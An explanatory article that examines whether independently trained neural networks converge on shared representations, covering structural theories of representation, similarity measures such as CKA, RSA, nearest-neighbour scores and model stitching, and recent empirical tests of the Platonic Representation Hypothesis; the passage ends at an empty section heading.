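# Convergent Representations in Independently Trained Models as Evidence About What They Represent

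## What is convergence supposed to show?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numerical settings until its outputs fit. As it learns, it forms internal codes for its inputs, which researchers call representations. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared these representations across separately trained networks and have often found the same inputs arranged in similar patterns, so that items close together in one network tend to be close together in another. "Convergence" refers both to this finding and to the stronger claim that networks grow more alike as they become more capable. Some researchers take it as a sign that the networks have found structure in the world. Others attribute it to shared training data, shared methods or the way researchers measure similarity. This empirical dispute rests on an older philosophical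 one about how an internal state, in a brain or a machine, comes to be about anything.

### How inputs become vectors

A network consists of layers of simple units. A photograph, for example, enters as a list of numbers that give the brightness of its pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The units of the next layer do the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the output. The results at any layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer.

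*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector to every input in some domain. Researchers also use the word for the vector itself. This usage leaves open whether a vector is about anything and, if so, what. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) contrasts it with the usage of philosophers of mind, who usually require a representation both to track some feature of the world and to play the right kind of role in the system that has it.

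The individual numbers in a vector mean little outside their own network. Training starts from random weights, so the seventh unit of one network need not play the same role as the seventh unit of another, which may not even have seven units. Suppose that a network with two units assigns (0, 0) to a picture of a cat, (1, 0) to a dog and (0, 5) to a truck, while another network assigns (2, 2), (2, 3) and (−3, 2) to the same pictures. In both networks, the cat is at distance 1 from the dog and 5 from the truck, and the dog is about 5.1 from the truck, because the second arrangement is the first one rotated by 90 degrees and shifted. The networks share the same representational geometry, which is the pattern of distances or similarities among the vectors.

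Neuroscientists meet the same obstacle when they compare a computer model with a brain. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, describes the difficulty of matching a model's units to recorded cells, or to the small volumes that a brain scanner measures. Comparing relations avoids this problem. Researchers tabulate how similarly each system represents every pair of inputs (Huh and colleagues call such a table a kernel) and score how well the two tables match. They still need to know which vector in one system goes with which vector in the other, but they normally do, because they gave both systems the same inputs, or gave one a picture and the other its caption.

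### One pattern, many targets

A long tradition in philosophy holds that a pattern of relations can be about something by mirroring it. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, gives the example of a topographic map of northern California, which on some accounts represents the terrain because the relations among its parts match the changes of altitude there. Such an account requires elements and relations in both the map and the terrain, and some way of matching the two sets of elements. The map's target is the things and relations it is about. Townsend (2023) describes attempts to apply this "structural-resemblance" view to neural networks, where the relations among a network's vectors would correspond to the organisation of some domain outside it.

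In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) defined precisely when two systems have the same structure. A set of objects with a relation R and a second set with a relation S have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of the first set have R exactly when their partners have S. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. Neither the objects nor the relations need to resemble each other. "Same structure" means little until someone specifies which relations count. Isaac notes that the whole numbers and the fractions match if the pairing only has to be one-to-one, but not if it must also preserve order, since between any two fractions there is always another.

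One of Newman's examples shows the difficulty. Four people, A, B, C and D, form a small society in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. A drawing of four dots on a circle, each joined to its neighbours, has the same structure. The drawing fits the four seasons just as well, if the relation is "comes directly before or after". This is a tie, meaning that two or more candidate targets fit one internal structure equally well, and studying the drawing alone cannot break it. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, calls this the uniqueness problem. Johnson defends a theory of mental representation based on structure-preserving maps, and concedes at the outset that any such structure will map onto more than one external system.

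Ties can also arise inside a single domain. Even if everyone agrees that the drawing is about the four people, it does not determine which dot stands for A, because one can rotate the ring or flip it over and every line still joins the dots it should. Of the 24 ways to assign four people to four dots, eight preserve all the acquaintances. Each of these rotations and flips is an automorphism, which is an isomorphism of a structure with itself. Irregularities reduce the number of automorphisms. If we add a fifth person who knows only A, just two remain, the one that leaves everybody in place and the one that swaps B and D. A rich and irregular structure may have only the one that leaves everything in place. That would settle which dot goes with which person, given that the drawing is about these people, but it would not rule out some other domain with the same pattern.

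Newman's objection goes further than the ring example. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman took this to mean that the world has a certain structure W under some relation whose character we don't know, and he replied that this claim is nearly empty. Given any collection with as many members as W has places, we can pair members with places in any way and count two members as related whenever W relates their places. The collection then has the structure W. Russell's logic allows this relation, because it treats a relation as the class of pairs (or longer sequences) that satisfy some condition, and a bare list can serve as the condition. So if any relation may count, every domain with enough members has the structure, and we learn only how many things the world contains when we ascribe the structure to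 it.

Newman thought it too weak a defence to admit only real relations and exclude those that somebody made up by listing pairs. Suppose that four events are named a, α, β and γ, and that the structure wanted is one in which a single event stands in a relation to each of the other three. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this structure, and although it is trivial, it is more than a list of pairs. The defender then has to say that some relations are important and others trivial, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect.

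Philosophers who reply to Newman often appeal to something like a natural target, whose objects and relations are fixed by the world rather than by an interpreter's choice. Acquaintance is plausibly such a relation, while difference of alphabet is not. But even if the restriction to natural targets can be justified, it rules out only the contrived rivals. The people and the seasons both meet the restriction, and the drawing still fits both.

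### The argument from agreement

Suppose now that many networks arrive at the same geometry, though different teams trained them, on different data and with different designs. It would be odd if so many separate processes had hit on one pattern by chance. And if some part of the world produced the pattern in all of them, that part has a claim to be the target which its isomorphic rivals lack. The seasons may share a structure with the circle of acquaintances, but they had no hand in the drawing. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

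1. The similarity is real. The networks do share a representational geometry, and the match is not a by-product of the method of measurement.
2. The similarity has a common cause. Something that acted on all the networks explains it.
3. That cause is the world. The networks agree because of structure in the things that their data record, and not because they share data, architecture or methods of training.
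4. The networks' states are therefore about that part of the world.

Experiments can directly test claims about similarity and its causes, although the effects of "the world" and "shared data" are hard to separate, since data reflect both the world's structure and the habits of the people who collected them. Inferring what the states are about is a different kind of step, and adding more networks does not help with it. If one drawing fits both the people and the seasons, so do a thousand copies of it. Any reason to think the drawings represent the people rather than the seasons has to come from their history.

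Appealing to causes also doesn't settle what a state represents. Landau and Keren illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A dog causes a certain state in an observer, but so do the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina, and in poor light a horse may cause the same state. Something must explain why the state is about dogs rather than retinal images or dogs-or-horses-at-dusk. A shared cause in the world would reduce the number of things the state could be about, but not to one.

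### From second-order isomorphism to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The practice of comparing relations comes from psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that psychologists should look for a likeness between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal counterparts, rather than between an individual object and its counterpart. They called this likeness a second-order isomorphism. Someone can think of a square without anything in the head being square, so long as the state for a square is closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a star. Isaac connects the idea with Shepard's experiments on mental rotation, in which people judged whether two pictures showed the same object from different angles. The time they took rose linearly with the angle between the two views. Shepard could establish this match without any theory of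 what the mental images consisted of.

In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland applied a related idea to neural networks. He held that activity patterns close together in a network's space are similar in meaning, a view critics named state-space semantics. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this presupposes an account of when two networks, or two people, have the same space. They argued that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same, and that asking whether two dimensions mean the same thing repeats the original question.

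In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed comparing the distances between points in each network, which avoids having to match the networks' dimensions. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and gave different networks different numerical encodings of the input as "sense organs". Three encodings represented light readings taken across the spectrum: plain decimals, binary digits, and bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth was each sample's serial number in the data set. For every network, they computed the distances between all pairs of samples at the hidden layer, which lies between input and output, and then correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights, and still above 0.8 for networks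 with different spectral encodings.

The second figure is less striking than it looks, because most of the encodings were similar to begin with. Laakso and Cottrell report that the decimal and bump encodings correlated almost perfectly before any training, and that the binary one correlated at about 0.6 with both. Only the serial numbers were nearly unrelated to the rest, and networks trained on them agreed less with the others. In a second experiment with a slightly different set-up, that agreement fell to about 0.3, which they attribute to shorter training. Network size hardly mattered, since networks with three to ten hidden units and the same encoding correlated at 0.93 on average. Even the serial numbers carried some information about colour, because the samples were sorted by colour category, and all the networks had to produce the same five labels. Much of the common cause of these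 networks' agreement therefore lies in the task that the experimenters set.

Churchland hailed the method as a decisive answer to the challenge before Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller comparison in 2000. Fodor and Lepore disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). They pointed out that the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, and a position in it records how active each neuron is, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as hard or soft and heavy or light. Finding similar activity in two brains is therefore not enough to show similar meanings without further argument.

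Fodor and Lepore give the example of two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two have similar concepts of a rock. This is a stronger objection to Churchland's idea of fitting a smaller space inside a larger one than to Laakso and Cottrell's method, because the belief should change the distances between rocks and turtles, and a comparison of all the distances could detect that. Laakso and Cottrell still need an argument, however, because they labelled every vector with the colour sample that had produced it, and these labels connect the vectors with colours. Without the labels, the distances would fit anything with the same pattern.

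The most ambitious version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and different modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text), are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". In their account, a photograph, X, and a written description, Y, are both projections of the same real world, Z. Networks trained on either one learn indirectly from Z, so their representations become aligned. Larger models trained on more data and more tasks have to capture more information about Z, so alignment should increase with scale. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall and Z as the world outside. Other researchers had already raised the possibility, under the name "Anna Karenina scenario", that all well-performing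 networks represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues add that this shared representation reflects the reality behind the data.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" defines a representation of reality as a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, that is, of how probable the various combinations of events are. It supports the hypothesis with measurements on vision and language models and a mathematical argument about an idealised world. An event in that world may be the state of things at a moment, or any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". The second option brings the hypothesis very close to the position that Newman attacked. A network that had captured the statistics of such a variable would have captured a pattern among indices, and we would still have to say what the indices stand for.

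Huh and colleagues also note that models that learn from different senses may lack the information to agree completely, since touch conveys the shape of an object but not its colour. They add that researchers often want systems that reason as people do, and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Either preference could make models alike for reasons that have little to do with Z.

Landau and Keren distinguish a modest and a strong reading of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that different models approach a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, which leaves the nature of the underlying reality open. The strong reading is that the models increasingly recover the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues encourage the strong reading when they compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories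 are getting closer to the truth. Landau and Keren think the evidence of alignment is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They think the strong reading also needs an account of what determines the content of a network's states.

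## How is the similarity of two networks measured?

The argument from agreement begins with the claim that separately trained networks share a representational geometry. To test this claim, researchers compute a similarity score from the vectors that two networks assign to n shared or paired inputs. Several such scores are in use, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks because each is affected by some differences between representations but not others.

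### The same up to what?

Table X holds one network's vectors, with one row per input and one column per unit, and table Y holds the other network's vectors. X and Y are almost never identical, so researchers have to decide which differences matter. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this decision as the choice of a group of transformations, such as all rotations and reflections. Two representations are equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other, and a score is invariant to the group if these transformations never change it.

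Klabunde and colleagues list six commonly used groups of transformations: reorderings of the units, rotations and reflections, uniform scaling (multiplying every number by the same positive factor), shifts, invertible linear maps, and affine maps, which combine a linear map with a shift. Some groups contain others, so rotations and reflections include reorderings, and affine maps include all the other groups. Calling two representations "the same" therefore always means that they match up to a transformation in one of these groups, or up to something looser.

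In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) recommend disregarding only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, rather than every invertible linear map, even though the next layer of a network can undo any such map and leave the output unchanged. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, its vectors for those inputs will usually be linearly independent, and an invertible linear map can carry them to any other independent set of the same size. A score invariant to all such maps therefore cannot tell any two of these representations apart. Kornblith and colleagues add that training is itself sensitive to scale, because it first picks up the directions in which the inputs vary most, and that networks with different random starting weights tend to develop representations with similar largest directions. Klabunde and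 colleagues point out that even rotation can be too much to disregard if someone has built word vectors in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

### Comparing all pairs of inputs

Huh and colleagues fill a network's kernel, its table of similarities, with inner products. The entry for inputs i and j is

K(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ,

which one gets by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Let L be the same table for the other network. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, first subtracts each unit's average over all inputs, so that the vectors are centred on zero. It then computes

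CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² ),

where every sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotations and reflections do not affect it because they preserve inner products. Centring removes shifts, and the denominator cancels uniform scaling. But CKA does change if one direction is stretched more than another, or if large distances grow relative to small ones. Researchers can also replace the inner product with a function that falls off quickly with distance, which gives more weight to close pairs.

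Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from neuroscience, uses a table of dissimilarities instead. In its common form one lists the dissimilarities of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs in each network, replaces them with their ranks, and correlates the two lists of ranks:

RSA = correlation( ranks of D_X, ranks of D_Y ).

The score depends only on the ranks of the dissimilarities, so any change that preserves their order does not affect it. Its other invariances depend on which dissimilarity is used. For instance, adding the same vector to every representation leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged but can change the angles.

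### Comparing neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues used for their main results, needs still less information. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in one network and N_Y(i) the corresponding set in the other. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

It is unaffected by any change that leaves each input with the same k neighbours, however much the distances change otherwise.

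Suppose that two networks, A and B, each assign a single number to five pictures, and let k = 1.

| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog | Horse | No |
| Dog | 1 | 4 | Cat | Horse | No |
| Horse | 3 | 3 | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Car | 10 | 10 | Truck | Truck | Yes |
| Truck | 15 | 15 | Car | Car | Yes |

Three of the five neighbours match, so the score is 0.6. If the networks were unrelated, B's nearest neighbour for each picture would be equally likely to be any of the other four, so on average a quarter of the neighbours would match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level is k/(n − 1) in general.

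The same two networks have a CKA of 0.96 and an RSA score of 0.94. They differ only in the position of the dog, which barely affects these scores. Coarse structure, here the wide gap between animals and vehicles, dominates any score that uses all the pairs. A neighbour score with a small k depends heavily on fine structure, such as the order of the animals. If researchers increase n by adding pictures but keep k fixed, each picture's nearest neighbours will lie closer to it, and the networks will have to agree about smaller differences.

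### Stronger and weaker criteria

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) orders such criteria by strength. Two networks that agree on all distances also agree on the order of those distances. If they agree on that order, they also agree on how the other inputs rank by distance from any given input, and therefore on which k are nearest to it. None of the reverse implications holds. For example, the distances in a network C could be the square roots of those in A, which is possible for five points in four-dimensional space. A and C would have the same order of distances and the same neighbours, so their RSA and neighbour scores would both be 1, but their CKA would be about 0.97.

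The implications hold only for exact agreement, which real networks never reach. When agreement is partial, a high score on a demanding criterion doesn't guarantee a high score on a weaker one. For example, CKA gives A and B a score of 0.96, almost as high as the score for A and C, although A and B disagree about two out of five neighbours. A score such as 0.96 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it and on which inputs.

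*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that branches off from this ordering and compares minimum spanning trees. A network's minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the least total length, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. In the example, A's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to truck. B's tree links cat to horse, horse to dog, dog to car and car to truck. The trees share two of their four links, dog to horse and car to truck, so the score is 0.5. Because at least one link must connect the animals to the vehicles, You and colleagues regard this as a global counterpart to the neighbour score. They also use a version of each score that gives a shared link or neighbour less weight the more the distance between the two inputs differs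 across the networks, to separate which inputs are related from how far apart they are.

Shi and colleagues prove that the order of all distances determines both the tree and the neighbour sets. Neither of these determines the other, so two networks can match on either one without matching on the other. They also observe that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in its idealised form, implies agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion in their ordering, whereas Huh and colleagues support it with evidence of neighbour overlap, which is close to the weakest.

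### How width and depth inflate a score

A similarity score also needs a baseline, which is the score that unrelated networks would get. Gröger and colleagues describe two ways in which unrelated networks can score high, and both get worse as networks get larger. These effects could therefore be mistaken for support for a hypothesis which predicts that larger networks are more alike.

The width of a representation is the number of units in its layer. Suppose that two networks of widths d_X and d_Y produce nothing but independent noise. Over n inputs, any unit of one network will still vary slightly in step with any unit of the other by accident, and for noise of unit variance the expected square of this accidental covariance is 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA, up to a constant factor, adds up these squares over all d_X × d_Y pairs of units. Squares are never negative, so the accidents cannot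 cancel, and the expected total is

d_X d_Y / (n − 1).

The denominator grows more slowly, so for two networks of equal width d, chance CKA is roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n. With 1,000 inputs and vectors of 100 numbers, that is about 0.1. The vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues compared had ratios of width to sample size between 0.19 and 8. At those ratios, chance similarity is substantial.

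Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple model with a shared signal and added noise, that CKA approaches 1 as width increases and n stays fixed, whatever the true similarity is. In a space with very many dimensions, such noisy vectors are all nearly the same distance apart. This happens in both networks, so their tables of pairwise similarities look alike. RSA largely avoids this distortion, since its chance level stayed near zero at every width they tried. The neighbour score's chance level does not depend on width.

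The other distortion comes from depth. Researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often score every pair of layers and report the best. Among many chance scores, the best will be well above the average. If the networks have L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A × L_B pairs, and Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum under chance is at most

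μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how widely chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Two networks of 12 layers have 144 pairs and two of 48 layers have 2,304, so the second term of the bound rises by about a quarter. The true inflation may be smaller, because adjacent layers tend to be similar and do not count as independent attempts. Still, larger models are usually both wider and deeper, and the maximum over layers then picks from a larger pool of chance scores that width has already raised.

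### Null calibration

The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose works with any of these scores. It compares the observed score with the scores that the same vectors produce when nothing connects the two networks' inputs:

1. Compute the score as usual, and call it s_obs. If the best layer pair is to be reported, s_obs is the maximum over all pairs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its vector for the cat may be paired with the other network's vector for the truck, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. When several layers are involved, each shuffle must apply to all of them, and one takes the maximum again each time.
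3. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s_obs, and let the threshold τ be the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
4. Rescale what lies above the threshold:

s_cal = max( (s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 ),

where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1.

An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. When the reported result is the highest score across layer pairs, the calibration should be applied to that maximum. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest score still gave inflated results.

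The five-picture example shows how much sample size matters. There are only 120 ways to pair A's pictures with B's, few enough to check them all. Twenty-two of these pairings give a neighbour score of 0.6 or more. The threshold is 0.8, so a score of 0.6 has a calibrated value of 0, even though it is well above the chance average of 0.25. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the chance average is below 0.01, and a score of 0.6 would be very strong evidence of a relationship.

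Calibration assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to account for the groups. The null hypothesis, that the two representations are unrelated, is also very weak. A test with enough pictures would reject it even for two networks that only separate animals from vehicles. A calibrated score above zero therefore shows that there is some similarity, but not what caused it. When Gröger and colleagues recalculated published comparisons of vision and language models with calibration, the increase of CKA with model size largely disappeared, while the neighbour score still increased. Shi and colleagues dispute what this implies.

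### Stitching networks together

All these scores describe the arrangement of vectors and take no account of what the rest of the network does with them. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites benchmark tests in which such scores missed changes that strongly affected a network's accuracy, and reacted to changes that made no difference to it. Model stitching is meant to avoid this. Researchers cut two trained networks, f and g, and join the front of f to the back of g with a small trainable layer T:

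h(x) = g_back( T( f_front(x) ) ).

In model stitching, researchers build a network h by connecting the early layers of a network f to the later layers of a network g through a map T. They keep f and g fixed, train only T, and count the networks as compatible if h performs about as well as g does alone. T is usually affine, so stitching ignores any affine difference that T can undo and any difference that does not affect the later layers of g. Stitching need not be symmetric, so f may stitch into g even when g does not stitch into f.

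Many researchers have taken successful stitching as a sign that two networks capture similar information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this with networks they knew to be different. In their images of handwritten digits, each digit had its own background colour, so a network could identify it by shape or colour. When they stitched a network trained to use only colour into one trained to use only shape, the combined network scored higher than the shape network did by itself.

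The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues trained a new one on plain patches of colour, with no digits. They stitched it into a network trained on grey digits and used the patches to train and test the stitch. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, while the digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task. Next they replaced the front network's output with artificial data, made by taking one random vector for each class and scattering points around it. When they stitched this noise into the later layers of a large image classifier, the classifier sorted the noise with 100% accuracy, compared with 76% on real photographs. At the earliest layers, its accuracy on the noise was below 5%.

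Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds in these cases because the vectors form well-separated clusters, and T only has to send each cluster to a place that the second network maps to the right label. In support, they report that accuracy fell as they spread the noise more widely around the ten centres in the digit version of the experiment. T can also change which cluster goes with which label. They stitched a digit network to itself so that it classified each 7 as an 8, and so on round the ten digits. As with the four dots, ten separate clusters can be matched with ten labels in many ways, and training T picks one of them.

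The experiments with patches and noise depart from normal practice, in which the stitch is trained on the second network's own task. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they had to do so to rule out leaked information. But the colour and shape networks met the usual conditions, and stitching did not distinguish them either. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because either no suitable map exists or the training did not find it. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives a bound on the error after stitching in terms of the alignment of the kernels, so similar geometry can help to explain why a stitch works. However, the experiments by Smith and colleagues show that one cannot infer from a working stitch that two networks represent similar information.

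Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trace the failure to what each network disregards. A network that relies on colour gives nearly the same vector to a red 3 and a red 8, while one that relies on shape does not. Ordinary stitching doesn't test whether two networks disregard the same differences. To test this, they adjust random noise until the front network gives it almost the same vector as a real image. They train T on many such artificial inputs, with the second network's response to them as the target, and then test the stitched network on real images. If the second network also treats each artificial input like the real image it was matched to, T learns a useful map. Otherwise, the targets are misleading and the stitched network does badly on real images. In their experiments, this test separated networks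 that relied on different cues but had appeared compatible under ordinary stitching. It also showed less similarity than earlier studies had reported between ordinary image classifiers and ones trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs.

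## How far do separately trained networks agree?

Between 2024 and October 2026, five research groups tried to determine how far separately trained networks agree, mostly using the same few dozen networks and the same 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They disagree more about which results would count as convergence than about the results themselves.

### The first measurements

Huh and colleagues began with vision alone, showing 1,000 photographs of places to 78 models and computing the mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) for pairs of models. They also tested every model on 19 image-classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance. The representations of models that solved many tasks agreed closely, while those of weak models varied more.

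This fits the hypothesis, but the 78 models were an uneven sample. Seventeen were vision transformers, a fairly recent design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Sixty had an older design, and most of these were each trained on a different data set, often one containing artificial images. The last was untrained. Ability therefore varied along with architecture and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the three made the strong models alike.

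To compare models across modalities, Huh and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to a vision model and its caption to a language model. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, released in 2022 and 2023. Some of the vision models had been trained to classify labelled photographs and others to fill in hidden patches. DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, and CLIP had learned to match images with captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers.

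The score rose roughly in a straight line with language ability, which Huh and colleagues measured by how well a model predicted a sample of web text. CLIP scored highest, as expected of a vision model trained with captions, and its score dropped after further training on image labels alone. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that of the ten pictures nearest to a given picture in the vision model, on average fewer than two were also among the ten nearest in the language model. That is still well above the score of about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or major differences.

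Before choosing this score, they tried CKA, which compares the whole tables of similarities, and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. When they restricted CKA to smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, the trend became clearer. The argument is reasonable, but a trend is weaker evidence when researchers choose a measure partly because it shows the trend.

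Some of the gap could come from the captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. To test this, Huh and colleagues had a language model condense very detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The two modalities agreed better when the captions were longer.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 items with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. They measured how each score correlated with the language models' ability before and after calibrating the score against shuffled pairings. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors fits the other after the best rotation. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

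Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in global structure was largely an effect of width and depth, though a weak correlation of 0.45 remains. The uncalibrated figure of 0.86 is surprising, because Huh and colleagues had seen hardly any trend in CKA. CKA trends seem to depend heavily on how researchers prepare and combine the vectors.

After calibration, the networks still agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues found no alignment after calibration even when they used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods, and present it as a weaker claim that the Platonic hypothesis implies. A test with video gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, and the neighbour score rose with language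 ability only for the two largest video models.

### Coarse and fine neighbours

The word "local" can mislead when the set of pictures is small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the ten nearest of 1,024 assorted pictures make up about 1% of the whole set. The nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be any other vehicle, and two networks can agree on it because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, the networks may make different but sensible choices. The vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same model of car.

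To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items as queries and enlarged the collection that neighbours could come from. They used up to one million items from Wikipedia and up to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, and removed duplicates. For DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA with three billion weights, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches they saw in the largest collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

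A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, which is below one in a million for a collection of this size. Koepke and colleagues reply that networks with the same representation would share their neighbours in a collection of any size, so beating chance is not the issue. If the networks agree on broad categories and little else, one would expect a score that is tiny but far above chance.

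Koepke and colleagues compared models from the same modality to test whether high scores are simply harder to achieve in a crowded collection, whichever networks are compared. In collections of up to one million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest neighbour for 59 to 62% of the queries, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35 to 45%. These pairs are closely related, so their agreement is not very surprising. DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained with different recipes, provide a more informative comparison. Their score was lower, but it also fell much less than the scores across modalities. Over the range of collection sizes where cross-modal agreement on the nearest neighbour fell about fiftyfold, no pair within a modality lost more than half of its score.

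The decline across modalities also persisted when Koepke and colleagues tried larger models and other model families, and when they chose the best pair of layers separately for each collection size. In another test, they had Google's Gemini model write new captions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. These captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew.

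When they set k to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew. Similarly, with a million items, the link with language ability disappeared at k = 10 but came back at k = 10,000. The trend that Huh and colleagues found is therefore a trend in coarse structure. The neighbourhoods that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration are coarse too, so the "local" agreement they kept and the "global" agreement they lost may be two measurements of the same broad categories.

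Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern for video and sound, in smaller experiments with collections of up to 100,000 items. The score for a fixed k fell, while the score for the nearest 1% stayed stable. Stronger language models agreed slightly better with the video model but no better with the audio model, although the audio captions were very short.

### Does agreement keep growing?

Huh and colleagues predicted that alignment would continue to rise as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones. On the original 1,024 items, they fitted a straight line relating the 19 older models' benchmark results to their alignment with DINOv2, then checked how well it predicted the newer models' alignment. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than using the newer models'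 average alignment for every model, and negative for predictions worse than that.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, models that beat the best older model were no better aligned with DINOv2. The result was similar for models trained only to predict text, so later training stages do not explain it. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the neighbour score with calibrated RSA or CKA, the trend linking benchmark performance to alignment did not hold on any of the six benchmarks.

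This is good evidence against a simple law connecting general capability with alignment, but weaker evidence that convergence has stopped. The original trend linked alignment to text prediction, and it still has some predictive value on that benchmark. A language model can also improve greatly at arithmetic without learning anything about what is in a photograph. Koepke and colleagues varied only the language model, apart from trying four sizes of DINOv2. They tried no newer kind of vision model in this test, and they acknowledge that a fixed vision model can limit the score.

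The captions may matter as well. Koepke and colleagues found that even language models from different families agreed less with one another on the original Wikipedia captions (an RSA score of 0.75) than on captions written by Gemini (0.92 or more). The original captions are too vague for a stronger language model to do much better than a weaker one.

### Many captions for one picture

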